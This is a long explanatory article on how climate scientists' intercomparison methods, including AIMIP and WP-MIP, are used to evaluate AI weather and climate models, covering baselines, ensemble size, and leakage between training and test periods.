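# Using climate model intercomparison methods to evaluate AI scientific forecasters

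## What AI weather and climate models are, and how climate scientists compare models

Climate scientists evaluate their models through intercomparison, in which many research groups run the same experiment and publish their outputs in the same format. They have relied on this method since the late 1980s because nobody can directly check a simulation of a climate that has not occurred yet. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the same difficulty. An AI weather model forecasts the weather from a known starting state. An AI climate model simulates the statistics of weather over years or decades, such as the average summer temperature or the frequency of heavy rain. In both, some or all of the calculations are learned from data instead of written by scientists as equations. AI weather models are more mature than AI climate models. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026),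 in *AI and climate modeling update*, judges that the leading weather models do well and sometimes beat physics-based models on some short-range measures, while AI climate models appear to do well in limited situations.

### How a physics-based model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, humidity, pressure and wind. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to compute how each quantity will change over the next few minutes, applies the change, and repeats the process from the result. A ten-day forecast and a century-long simulation use the same loop and differ mainly in how long it runs. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes in 1904 and dates the first computer forecast to 1950.

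A box in a global climate model is often about 100 kilometres across, while a thundercloud may be only a few kilometres wide, so the model can't simulate the cloud directly. Modellers therefore add approximate formulas, called parameterizations, which estimate the combined effect of clouds, rain and turbulence from the box averages. They tune these formulas, largely by hand, until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. Smaller boxes would leave less to approximate, but halving their width quadruples the number of columns and requires time steps half as long, so the model needs about eight times as much computation.

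Much of the doubt about physics-based projections arises because the tuned formulas, unlike the equations of motion, may not hold in every climate.

### How an AI model learns from ERA5

An AI model replaces some or all of this calculation with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the network on examples of how the atmosphere changes. Raw observations are hard to use for this because weather stations cluster on land and satellites measure many quantities only indirectly. Most developers instead use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF made it by repeatedly running a physics-based model a few hours forward and adjusting the result towards the observations available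 for that time. ERA5 provides a complete hourly map of the atmosphere back to 1940.

In training, the network receives the ERA5 atmosphere at noon on some past date and predicts the atmosphere at six that evening. The training program measures the squared difference between the prediction and ERA5's map for that hour, then adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across decades of data. To make a longer forecast, the finished model takes its own output as the next input. The resulting programs can be short. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,417 lines of code in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, against 376,578 in a physics-based atmospheric model from the US weather agency.

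Observations keep ERA5's temperatures and winds close to reality but do not constrain its surface rainfall or flows of radiation. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *ACE2* that ERA5's rainfall and radiation show appreciable errors when compared with satellite and ground-station measurements. An AI model that reproduced ERA5's rain perfectly would partly reproduce the parameterizations of ECMWF's model, because ERA5's rain depends on them. Shipway and colleagues think people often overlook that most AI models contain physics-based modelling indirectly, through their training data.

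### Three designs

**Step-by-step learned models** replace the whole calculation. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, describes the atmosphere in eight layers on a grid of about 100 kilometres and moves it forward in six-hour jumps:

state(*t* + 6 hours) = *f*(state(*t*), forcing(*t*))

Here *f* is a neural network with 450 million adjustable values. The forcing is everything the user prescribes, chiefly sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and the concentration of carbon dioxide. ACE2 was trained on forecasts of only two steps, or twelve hours. Even so, when Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran it from January 1940 to the end of 2020, it stayed stable and followed the long-term warming closely. Another run lasted 1,000 years without drifting. ACE2 simulates about 1,500 years in a day on one graphics processor, roughly 100 times faster than SHiELD, the physics-based atmosphere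 model that its developers used for comparison. A correction inside each step keeps the total mass of dry air constant and balances the moisture budget, but there is no equivalent correction to conserve energy.

**Hybrid models** keep part of the physics. In NeuralGCM, Kochkov and colleagues at Google retained a conventional solver for large-scale motion and put a neural network in place of the parameterizations:

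rate of change of state = physics(state) + network(column, forcing)

The physics term computes how air and heat move around the globe under gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network takes one vertical column of air at a time and estimates how clouds, rain and radiation change it. Builders of earlier hybrids had usually trained the network separately and then inserted it into an existing model, which risked making the combination drift or become unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote their solver so that the training program could trace an error in a forecast of several days back through the equations to the network's parameters. This reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. They started 37 simulations from different dates in 1980, and 22 ran for the full 40 years. In November 2026 Ai2 announced NeuralGCM+, a three-year project to join the model to an ocean and sea ice and to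 add more established physics.

**Generators of independent weather snapshots** do not step through time at all. NVIDIA's cBottle, short for "Climate in a Bottle", draws a complete state of the atmosphere at random from a learned probability distribution:

state ~ *p*(state | sea surface temperature, time of day, time of year)

*Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion model, the type of model behind many AI image generators. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in stages until a plausible weather map remains. One network generates a global map at a resolution of about 100 kilometres, and another sharpens it to 5 kilometres. To imitate a long simulation, the model generated a separate snapshot for every hour from 1940 to 2021. No snapshot depends on the one before, so errors cannot build up. A user can also request a rare event, such as a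 tropical cyclone in a chosen place, without searching through centuries of output.

Because the snapshots are independent, a storm in one does not continue into the next. Monthly averages also vary too little, because differences between independent snapshots average out more than they do in real weather, which persists for days. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that links the random noise from one snapshot to the next. The snapshots then change smoothly, but the developers do not expect them to follow the true dynamics of the atmosphere.

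### Weather forecasts and climate projections

A skilful weather forecast depends on knowing the current state of the atmosphere accurately, because the atmosphere is chaotic and two states that are almost identical today will have little in common in a few weeks. Climate is what remains predictable once the starting state no longer matters. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 3 July 2080, but the range of likely July weather depends on the forcing: greenhouse gases, sunlight, the Earth's orbit and airborne particles. For a model of the atmosphere alone, sea surface temperature is also forcing. For example, Watt-Meyer and colleagues started runs of ACE2 one day apart in 1940, and the runs showed the same long-term warming. In the 1,000-year run, the forcing repeated every year, and the average climate was nearly identical from one century to another.

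This difference determines what an evaluator can check. A ten-day forecast can be checked ten days later, and so can each new forecast after it. Kochkov and colleagues could score NeuralGCM on 732 forecasts from 2020, two for each day. RealClimate's *¡AI Caramba!* (2024), an essay on a climate scientists' blog, cites 45 years of skilful weather predictions and their outcomes, and new weather mostly falls within the range of that experience. Nobody can check a projection for 2080 until 2080, long after people have had to decide about reservoirs and sea walls. Even then there will be only one outcome to check it against. And because the projection assumes that emissions follow a particular path, there may never be a clean test of it.

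Past climate is a poor substitute because it covers only a narrow range of forcing. The RealClimate essay therefore argues that AI weather models will not become climate models on their own. They lack the relevant inputs, and even if those were added, the record contains too little variation in them to determine how the climate responds.

### AMIP and CMIP

Physics-based modellers had faced this problem decades earlier. In the early 1980s the American scientist Robert Cess organised FANGIO, a comparison in which several groups ran their models with the same prescribed sea surface temperatures. According to *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024), FANGIO produced the first multi-model estimates of how strongly the climate responds to forcing and was the basis for the Atmospheric Model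 Intercomparison Project (AMIP). Henn and colleagues date AMIP to 1989 and call it the first coordinated intercomparison of physics-based climate models.

In AMIP, every group runs its atmosphere model over the same recent decades with the observed history of sea surface temperature and sea ice. Because all the models use the same ocean conditions, if two of them produce different rainfall over India, the cause lies in the atmosphere and land models (or in chance). This design also limits what AMIP can establish. The prescribed ocean conditions already contain much of the observed warming, so a model that warms correctly in an AMIP run is responding to warming the organisers supplied, not predicting global warming.

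The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, CMIP, added the ocean. Its models calculate the sea's temperature themselves, which allows modellers to ask what happens when carbon dioxide rises. CMIP has now reached its seventh phase. To take part, a group must run a core set of experiments called the DECK, which Henn and colleagues list as follows:

- an AMIP simulation, with the observed sea surface;
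- a pre-industrial simulation with the ocean included, which shows how much the climate wanders when nothing pushes it;
- a historical simulation, with the forcings of the industrial era, for comparison with the record;
- a simulation in which carbon dioxide grows by 1% a year for 140 years, by which time it has quadrupled (1.01^140 ≈ 4);
- a simulation in which carbon dioxide quadruples at once, which isolates the model's response from the pace of the change.

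Only the AMIP and historical runs can be checked against observations. The carbon dioxide experiments are deliberately artificial and are designed to show how models differ. CMIP also established shared file formats and public archives, so people can use standard software to examine models they did not build.

AI climate models now have their own intercomparison project, AIMIP, which uses the oldest experiment in this system, AMIP. The AIMIP organisers have left ocean-coupled experiments for later phases, when suitable AI models are more mature. A sister project, WP-MIP, compares weather models of every design.

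### Why simulations disagree

Two simulations of the future may differ because of natural variation in the weather, differences between the models, or different assumptions about what people will do. Climate scientists distinguish these causes because each needs a different remedy.

**Internal variability** is the difference between runs that arises from chaotic weather alone. Modellers measure it by running one model several times from slightly different starting states. Watt-Meyer and colleagues did this with SHiELD, running it twice with identical forcing. In ten-year averages, the error of the ACE2 version trained on SHiELD was typically only 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between the two SHiELD runs. Without the second SHiELD run, a reader might have attributed all of that error to faults in ACE2.

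**Structural uncertainty** comes from how models are built. Two navigation apps may estimate 30 and 40 minutes for the same journey because their makers treat congestion differently, and checking one app repeatedly won't reveal the difference. In climate models, the best-known source is clouds, which Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) identifies as the factor that makes future warming so hard to predict. Scientists can detect structural uncertainty only by comparing models that are built differently, which is the purpose of an intercomparison project.

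**Scenario uncertainty** is uncertainty about what the forcing will be. The commuter's fuel bill in five years depends on whether they still drive to work, and a better app can't predict that. Modellers deal with this uncertainty by running their models with several possible emissions paths and reporting the result for each.

AI models take so little compute that a group can do thousands of runs and measure internal variability very well. It can also try more scenarios, provided its model responds correctly to forcing. But a thousand runs of one model share that model's faults, and AI models with different designs may still share the faults of ERA5.

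### Whether AI climate models can earn trust the same way

Ullrich and colleagues, twelve researchers at US national laboratories and universities, argue that AI climate models should earn trust the way physics-based models did. People use climate models to simulate conditions outside the instrumental record, so they argue that matching the record is not enough and that a model must get the right answer for the right reasons. Physics-based models are easier to trust in this respect because their builders wrote physical laws into them. If a model does not enforce those laws, its developers must show that it obeys them anyway. Ullrich and colleagues point out that climate scientists have long faced the question of how to trust a model when nobody knows the right answer. The field's working answer has been intercomparison, along with tests that start with very simple situations and gradually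 add complexity.

Ullrich and colleagues draw five recommendations from this. Developers should build on the existing experience, software and data of intercomparison, assemble simplified tests of basic behaviour, and study AI models alongside other kinds of climate model. The community should agree on an evaluation framework that can grow, and a trusted independent party should run regular comparisons. Independence matters because developers who choose the measures can choose ones that make their models look good. Ullrich and colleagues also respond to the objection that groups would simply train their models to score well. They argue that a group that has to publish its results on every measure will find it nearly impossible to optimise them all at once.

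Most physics-based climate models explicitly conserve little beyond mass, and conserving mass and energy does not usefully constrain equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists came to trust these models through long scrutiny as well as because of their equations, and AI models could be scrutinized in the same way.

The comparison may instead favour AI models unfairly, because matching the record is weaker evidence of skill for a model fitted to it. Ullrich and colleagues raise this concern themselves. Modellers tune physics-based models to observations too, but the equations of motion limit what tuning can change. In a fully learned model, the training data determine nearly everything, and the model may reproduce past statistics without representing the processes that produced them. Schmidt says more bluntly that these models learn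 correlations and rely on them persisting. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network learns to rely on that similarity. If someone suddenly warms the ocean in a simulation, the network may keep the air much as it was, whereas a physics-based model would warm it.

ACE2's record gives some support to each side. Its developers trained it to predict twelve hours ahead, so training did not directly reward its stable 81-year run or realistic warming trend. But they trained several versions and kept the one whose multi-year averages came closest to the reference data, so they selected it partly for its long-run climate. ACE2 also did about as well in 2001–2010, a decade that its developers had held back, but that decade falls between training years and does not test the model in a climate warmer than those in its training data.

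Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature rise together in the historical record. In a further experiment, Watt-Meyer and colleagues separated them in ACE2 by holding carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the ocean warmed as observed. Most of the warming near the surface should have remained, since the ocean and sea ice drive most of it in such a run. Instead, much of it disappeared, mainly over land at high latitudes. ACE2 had matched the warming well when both inputs had their historical values, so no comparison with the record would have exposed the fault.

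Ai2, which builds ACE2, now says that models trained only on historical data struggle to make reliable projections of climates that nobody has experienced. The dispute is therefore smaller than it first appears. Ullrich and colleagues never proposed trusting AI models because they match the past, and the worry about fitted models is a strong reason to adopt the rest of their programme. That worry does change how much each kind of evidence should count. A good match to the last forty years is substantial evidence for a physics-based model, but it is closer to a minimum requirement for a model trained on those years. Most of the evidence for the trained model has to come from data it never saw and from experiments, like the one with carbon dioxide, that separately vary factors that changed together in the historical record.

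## Setting up a fair comparison

Two models can give different results because the models differ or because they ran under different conditions. One may have had better starting data, more years of training or an easier period to simulate. Intercomparison organisers try to rule out such differences in conditions in advance, and two projects have recently done this for AI models.

The first is AIMIP Phase 1, for climate. *AIMIP Phase 1 Specification* (Bretherton, 2025) sets out its rules, and Henn and colleagues published the first results in 2026, covering eight models from six groups. The second is WP-MIP, for weather, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) supports. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts from eleven institutions, mostly national weather services, using ten physics-based models, six AI models and three hybrids. Institutions,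 companies and academics had been evaluating such models separately. According to ECMWF's background notes for WP-MIP, national weather centres needed a comparison with broad international participation.

### The question

WP-MIP has a fairly narrow purpose. Weather services have to decide which kinds of model to use, so the organisers want to know the strengths and weaknesses of each kind in forecasts of up to ten days.

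AIMIP has broader goals. Bretherton lists three: to compare the average climate, trends and variability in simulations of recent decades; to get AI developers to publish output in CMIP's format; and to make AI models more visible and credible while learning where they fail. He adds that the project is "not a beauty contest", because newer models will probably overtake the current ones before anyone finishes analysing the results.

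*Geoscientific Model Development*, the journal considering the AIMIP paper, publishes its reviews openly. In *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"* (2026), an anonymous referee recommended major revisions, objecting first that the project has no single primary question. The referee counted several purposes in the paper, including setting a data standard, checking long-term stability, testing responses to a warmer ocean and finding out how a model's architecture (the internal design of its network) affects its behaviour. These purposes need different experiments. Organisers can test whether AI models remain stable for 46 years with whatever model each group brings, but to test whether architecture matters, they have to keep everything else the same. The referee asked for one main question, criteria for success and a table of the differences between the models.

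In October 2026, a second anonymous referee thought the paper framed its goals and limits properly and was ready to publish. By mid-November, Henn and colleagues had not posted a reply to either referee. The first referee's objection is strongest on architecture, which is a stated aim of the paper that its design cannot achieve. The objection is weaker against the project's more exploratory aims.

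### The common experiment

AIMIP uses the AMIP experiment, which prescribes ocean conditions. Every model starts on 1 October 1978 and runs to the end of 2024. Analysts ignore the first three months because the models are still settling. Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*, explains that the organisers kept the scope narrow so that many groups could join.

Even supplying the ocean data took some care. CMIP already has a standard monthly file, but it ends in 2022 and causes small errors in sea ice. The file gives one value for the middle of each month, and the model draws straight lines between them. For months of equal length, the average over a month is then:

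monthly average = 1/8 × previous value + 3/4 × this month's value + 1/8 × next value

CMIP's method chooses monthly values so that, when a model interpolates between them, each month's average matches the observed one. Suppose a patch of sea has no ice this month, but the previous month's value is 1 (full cover) and the next is 0. This month's value must then be −1/6, which is impossible for ice cover. The method resets such values to zero, which slightly distorts the yearly average. Ai2 therefore made a new file from ERA5, using averages over the four weeks around the start of each month. Linear interpolation between those averages can't produce impossible values such as negative ice cover. The monthly averages differ slightly from the observed ones, but the yearly average is right, and Ai2's own model produced nearly the same climate with this file as with daily data.

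For WP-MIP, each centre makes 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every third day of 2024. Weather systems last for days, so forecasts that start a day apart tend to share errors, while those that start three days apart are nearly independent. The organisers chose 2024 because many AI models had trained on data up to 2022, and some developers had then fine-tuned them on later data. But a single year contains few rare events and is too short to measure how skill varies with slow changes in the ocean. Centres can also submit daily forecasts for tropical cyclones and extend their forecasts to 15 days.

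### What is held fixed

Standard AIMIP models may learn only from ERA5, and only from 1979–2014. This includes any data that developers use to choose settings. The years 2015–2024 are for testing, and Bretherton asks groups not to "game" them. He also withheld carbon dioxide as an input, because networks struggle to separate its effects from those of ocean temperature. A group that wants to use other data can submit a custom version with "-custom" in its name. Almost everything else is up to the developers, and the entries are very different:

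| Model | Group | How it produces a climate |
|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Ai2 | Learned model with six-hour steps, a version of ACE2 without carbon dioxide |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather group | Learned step-by-step model, with no random element |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | Adds learned random variations to ArchesWeather's output |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Generates eight snapshots a day |
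| DLESyM | University of Washington | Learned model with six-hour steps, normally joined to a learned ocean |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Learned model with one-month steps |
| NeuralGCM | Google Research | Hybrid model on a grid of about 300 kilometres |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | NeuralGCM with a network that sharpens its output to about 100 kilometres |

These are not eight independent models. NeuralGCM-HRD is NeuralGCM with finer output, and ArchesWeatherGen builds on ArchesWeather.

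The variety also makes it hard to explain why one model does better than another. ACE2.1 and MD-1.5, for example, both use a spherical Fourier neural operator, a type of network designed for data on a sphere. But ACE2.1 moves forward six hours at a time and MD-1.5 a month at a time, and they differ in resolution, training method and the years they learned from. If one simulates the climate better, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. The first referee concludes that AIMIP can compare complete modelling systems but can't isolate the effect of architecture, because architecture varies along with training, time step, data processing and intended purpose. Comparisons of physics-based models have much the same limitation, since models from two centres rarely differ in only one component. To isolate architecture, one group would have to train several networks with the same data, time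 step and training objective.

Some conditions that were meant to be fixed also varied in practice. The University of Washington submitted an existing version of DLESyM, trained on data from January 1983 to June 2016, so its training data included 18 months of the ten-year test period. Henn and colleagues disclose this and say it may help DLESyM in the test years, though its training data also left out 1979–1982. The referee wants the figures to mark DLESyM as an exception and objects to calling its test fully out-of-sample.

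Many networks need a sea surface temperature in every grid cell, including those over land, where none exists. Some groups filled the land cells with a constant, DLESyM's developers interpolated across the continents, and others merged the ocean data with land values. So when the organisers asked for extra runs with the ocean 2 or 4 K warmer, the models did not all receive the same change.

WP-MIP leaves training to the centres but controls the starting data. A forecast begins from an analysis, a map of the current atmosphere that a centre makes from new observations and its own model, much as ECMWF made ERA5. Each centre can submit two sets of forecasts, which the organisers call streams. One starts from the centre's own analyses, as in daily operation, and the other starts from ECMWF's analyses, which are the same for every centre.

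Forecasts within the shared stream show how the models compare when they start from the same data. Comparing the two streams shows how much of a centre's error comes from its starting data. Since ECMWF's own forecasts are the same in both streams, an evaluator can split another centre's deficit into two parts:

total deficit = error(own model, own data) − error(ECMWF model, ECMWF data)

part due to starting data = error(own model, own data) − error(own model, ECMWF data)

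part due to the model = error(own model, ECMWF data) − error(ECMWF model, ECMWF data)

For example, suppose a centre's five-day temperature error is 2.0 K when its model starts from its own data and 1.7 K when it starts from ECMWF's data, while ECMWF's error is 1.6 K. Of the 0.4 K deficit, 0.3 K comes from the starting data and 0.1 K from the model. The centre would reduce its error more by improving its starting data than by rebuilding its model. Similarly, in the first WP-MIP results, the error of the German weather service's physics-based model became indistinguishable from ECMWF's when the model started from ECMWF's data.

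The calculated split is only approximate, because a model may develop extra errors when it starts from another centre's data. One US physics-based model developed a lasting warm bias when it started from ECMWF's analyses.

The results for AI models are harder to interpret. The Canadian and US weather services' AI models also improved with ECMWF's data, perhaps because they make good use of a more accurate starting point. But both were trained on ERA5 and ECMWF analyses, so they may do better with data that resembles their training data. The German weather service has an AI model that was trained on neither, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect it to help settle the question. If it also improves with ECMWF's data, resemblance to the training data is a less likely explanation.

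### Outputs and format

An AIMIP group submits monthly averages of temperature, humidity and wind at seven heights, plus surface quantities such as rainfall and pressure. The files follow CMIP's conventions for names, units and layout. For example, one file might be:

`tas_Amon_ACE_aimip_r1i1p1f1_gn_197810-202412.nc`

Here `tas` is air temperature two metres above the ground, `Amon` means monthly atmospheric data, `ACE` is the model, and `aimip` is the experiment. The code `r1i1p1f1` identifies the run, `gn` means the data are on the model's own grid, and the dates come last. Standard climate-model software can therefore also read AI output. PCMDI's *AIMIP*, a prototype web page from a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, already has interactive plots of AI models, based on a method for evaluating conventional climate models.

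The choice of outputs limits what anyone can study later. Bretherton estimated that one run would take 5 gigabytes as monthly data and about 160 as daily data, so he requested daily data only for the first 15 months and for 2024, and made it optional. One year of daily data is enough to check whether a model's day-to-day weather is roughly realistic, but not to study heatwaves across four decades. The referee points out that the AIMIP paper names extremes as a target, but its daily evaluation mainly measures the size of day-to-day variations in 1979.

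Not every group could supply every field. The ArchesWeather models have no rainfall output, and some groups submitted pressure at the surface while others submitted pressure at sea level. Some fields also come from a separate network that works from the simulated atmosphere. If NeuralGCM-HRD has a small error in temperature near the ground, that may be partly because of the network that sharpens the output. The referee asks Henn and colleagues to make clear when a score mainly tests this kind of component.

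WP-MIP's organisers put all forecasts on a common 0.25° grid, about 28 kilometres at the equator, with output every six hours. Most AI weather models use a similar grid. The organisers chose single forecasts over ensembles because storing ensembles would have required a coarser grid. The finer grid preserves detail about extreme weather, but without ensembles, researchers can't use the archive to test how well a model estimates the uncertainty in its forecast.

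### Baselines and reference data

To interpret an AI model's error, an evaluator needs to know how large an error a good conventional model would make. Henn and colleagues used a single run of one physics-based model, GFDL-CM4 from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). That run ends in 2014, where the AMIP simulations for CMIP's sixth phase generally stop, so the paper has no physics-based comparison for the test decade. If an AI model gets worse after 2014, a reader can't tell whether a physics-based model would have too. The referee recommends treating GFDL-CM4 as context and not as a representative of physics-based models.

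Most of the AI models have smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, but they have an advantage because the reference is ERA5, which they trained on and which nobody tuned GFDL-CM4 to match. GFDL-CM4 also has an advantage, since conventional AMIP runs include changing greenhouse gases, which AIMIP withheld from the AI models.

Later studies have used stronger baselines. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared AIMIP with five physics-based models, each with at least ten runs. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, used two sets of physics-based simulations. The first includes the full history of greenhouse gases and other influences. The second holds these at pre-industrial levels and changes only the ocean, which is much closer to what the AI models received.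 Between 1981 and 2014, land warmed by 0.90 K on average in the first set and by 0.60 K in the second, so an AI model that warmed by 0.60 K would look poor only against the first.

WP-MIP needs a reference to score its many physics-based models against, but any analysis it uses will contain some of the errors of the model that helped to make it. If a centre's model is 1 K too warm over a remote ocean with few observations, its analysis will be too warm there as well, because there is little data to correct it. Scored against that analysis, the centre's warm forecast looks perfect and a rival's accurate forecast looks 1 K too cold. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore score every forecast against analyses from five centres (the Canadian, UK and US weather services, ECMWF and the Russian Academy of Sciences) and give each analysis equal weight. This reduces the advantage but doesn't remove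 it, since a centre whose analysis is among the five still has one favourable reference. They also plan to include satellite-based estimates of rainfall, which don't come from any of the competing models.

### The number of runs

AIMIP required five runs of each model to measure internal variability, but let groups choose how to make the runs differ. DLESyM's developers started their runs on five successive days, while the ArchesWeatherGen runs used different random numbers. NVIDIA combined different saved versions of cBottle's network and used a different method of generating noise for one of the five runs. The spread between cBottle's runs therefore reflects differences in the network and the method as well as chaotic weather.

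Five is also a small number. The average of a few runs still contains some chance variation, which makes models look more different from each other than they are. If each run varies around the model's true average with variance σ², then:

apparent variance between models = true variance between models + σ²/*n*

where *n* is the number of runs per model. For monthly temperature over land, Landsberg and colleagues found an average variance between runs of about 2.4 K² in five of the AIMIP models. With five runs each, chance adds about 0.5 K² to the apparent disagreement between them. With 20 runs it would add only 0.12 K². A physics-based group with 20 runs per model would therefore seem to agree better than an AI group with five, even if the models disagreed equally. To avoid this, Landsberg and colleagues repeatedly drew five runs at random from each physics-based model when measuring disagreement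 between models.

Baxter and colleagues also warn that having only five runs limits how well researchers can estimate a model's spread and test for statistical significance. They made 37 runs each of earlier versions of NeuralGCM and ACE2. At ACE2's speed, each extra AIMIP simulation would take only about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

WP-MIP has only one forecast per model and starting date in each stream, so the 122 dates serve as its repeated trials. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues estimate uncertainty by randomly resampling the results 1,000 times and measuring how much the average changes. This shows whether a difference in average skill is likely to be due to chance, at least for weather like that of 2024.

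### The public archive

Henn and colleagues' paper describes only a first set of tests. The German Climate Computing Center hosts the AIMIP simulations, so anyone can run more. Landsberg and colleagues and Baxter and colleagues both published independent analyses within months. Bretherton also asked groups to share their trained networks and to report failed runs, including how long the model ran before failing. Without those reports, an archive would contain only the models that worked.

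In June 2026 the journal's executive editor, Juan Antonio Añel, objected that the paper relied on sites such as GitHub, which don't guarantee to keep files for decades or to stop authors from deleting them. He rejected a first revision in July and accepted a second after Henn's group listed permanent, citable copies of all the code and data.

WP-MIP's archive held 42 sets of forecasts and 31 terabytes of data in July 2026. Centres can add new forecasts but can't change old ones, so nobody can replace a poor result after seeing its score.

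### Intercomparisons and leaderboards

Machine-learning researchers usually compare models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test data and metrics. They often rank the models on a leaderboard. Henn describes WeatherBench (now WeatherBench 2) as a leaderboard for AI weather models. When people agree on what a good result is, as they largely do for weather forecasts, developers can use a leaderboard to find out quickly whether a new model beats the old ones. Henn notes that the right measures for AI climate models are less obvious.

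A developer can also train a model to do well on the score itself. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* explains that forecasters traditionally calculated scores after making a forecast, but many AI developers now use the same scores in training. Some of those scores reward forecasts that are too smooth. A model with smaller errors over a few days may still have a larger bias over decades or respond less accurately to forcing, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out.

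The main product of an intercomparison is the set of simulations. Researchers can apply measures that nobody had thought of when the developers trained their models and investigate why two models disagree even if both score well. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say that WP-MIP complements WeatherBench 2 but is closer in design to CMIP than to a standard AI benchmark. Intercomparisons and benchmarks overlap, however. Henn calls AIMIP a "shared benchmark experiment", and anyone can turn its published errors into a ranking.

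Intercomparisons are also slow. Bretherton released the first version of the AIMIP rules in July 2025, and the results appeared in May 2026, by which time developers had moved on to newer versions of their models. A fixed test period becomes outdated too. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect new AI models to include 2024 in their training, which would spoil WP-MIP's test year. They think future rounds may have to abandon forecasts of past weather, but they have not yet worked out a replacement.

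## Keeping the test period separate from the training data

AIMIP and WP-MIP both rely on hindcasts, which are forecasts or simulations of past periods. An evaluator can score a hindcast immediately instead of waiting days or decades. But because the outcome is on record, information about it can reach the model before the test. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, and it can make a model that has memorized the outcome look like one that can predict it.

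### Dividing the record

Developers usually divide the record into three parts. They fit the network on the training years, use the validation years to choose between versions of it, and run the chosen version on the test years. According to Henn and colleagues and Baxter and colleagues, developers of AI climate models have divided it in quite different ways:

| Model | Training years | Validation years | Test years |
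|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2, original version | 1940–1995, 2011–2019, 2021–2022 | 1996–2000 | 2001–2010 |
| NeuralGCM, earlier version | 1979–2017 | 2018 | 2019–2023 |
| ACE2.1, for AIMIP | 1979–2008 | 2009–2014 | 2015–2024 |
| MD-1.5, for AIMIP | 1985–2014 | 1979–1984 | 2015–2024 |

All of them use unbroken blocks of years. If developers assigned days to the three parts at random, most test days would fall next to a training day with nearly the same weather. This problem would be worse for a model like ArchesWeather. Its developers trained it on 24-hour averages from overlapping windows, so neighbouring examples share most of their data.

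AIMIP also places its test period after all the permitted training years, whereas the original ACE2's test decade lies between training years. Every year in AIMIP's test period was warmer than any permitted training year. This makes the test harder and closer to what people want from a climate model.

### Overlap and selection

The simplest kind of leakage is overlap between training and test years, like the 18 months of DLESyM's training data that fall in AIMIP's test decade. A less obvious kind comes from ERA5, which ECMWF builds in twelve-hour blocks, so the map for noon GMT uses observations made up to nine hours later. A hindcast that starts from that map has a small advantage, because a forecaster working at noon would not have had those observations. When Remi Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast in 2023, they started its forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 includes observations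 from only three hours ahead.

A developer can also leak information without training on any test data, by trying several versions of a model on the test years and keeping the best. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but chance shifts each one's score by about 2% (one standard deviation). The best of the ten will look about 3% better on the test years than it would on new data. Developers can avoid this by using the validation years to choose between versions.

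AIMIP's rules prohibit selection on 2015–2024, but developers' knowledge of those years can still influence their models. The original ACE2 trained on seven of those years. Ai2 retrained ACE2.1 without them but kept most of the design, so the design may still reflect some knowledge of the test decade. Developers also know that the decade was unusually warm, and could discard a version that stayed cool. Baxter and colleagues found that ACE2.1, MD-1.5 and cBottle were 0.85 to 1.1 K too cold over land in the test decade, so at least three groups do not seem to have done this.

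### The carbon dioxide clock

Some inputs let a model infer the date. The yearly average of carbon dioxide has risen throughout the satellite era, so each year has its own value. An average of about 365 parts per million occurred only around 1998, at the end of one of the strongest El Niños on record. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and changes weather around the world. A network given the concentration can learn what the atmosphere did at 365 parts per million without learning how it responds to a warm Pacific. It would do well in training, but what it learned would not help in the test decade, when every concentration is new.

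Henn and colleagues withheld carbon dioxide from the standard AIMIP models because, they say, earlier experience had shown that this input can lead to overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training data that do not carry over to new data. They also withheld every other human influence on the Earth's energy balance, so the only inputs that vary are the ocean surface, sea ice and sunlight.

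AIMIP's rule can make models less accurate because it leaves out carbon dioxide, which affects the atmosphere. ACE2.1 warms far too little, unlike the original ACE2, and Henn and colleagues think the missing carbon dioxide is the likely reason. However, the experiment with constant carbon dioxide had already shown that the original ACE2 depended too heavily on the gas, so the rule may have mainly exposed an existing weakness.

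Withholding carbon dioxide data does not prevent an AI forecaster from identifying the date, because it can also use the pattern of sea surface temperature, which is slightly different each month.

### A memorised wind cycle

The clearest known case of memorisation in an AI climate model involves the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which winds in the stratosphere above the equator alternate between easterly and westerly over a cycle of roughly 28 months. In their comparison of the AIMIP models, Baxter and colleagues correlated the simulated winds at a height of about 20 kilometres with those in ERA5. For cBottle, the correlation was 0.98 in all five runs from 1980 to 2014, but it fell to −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

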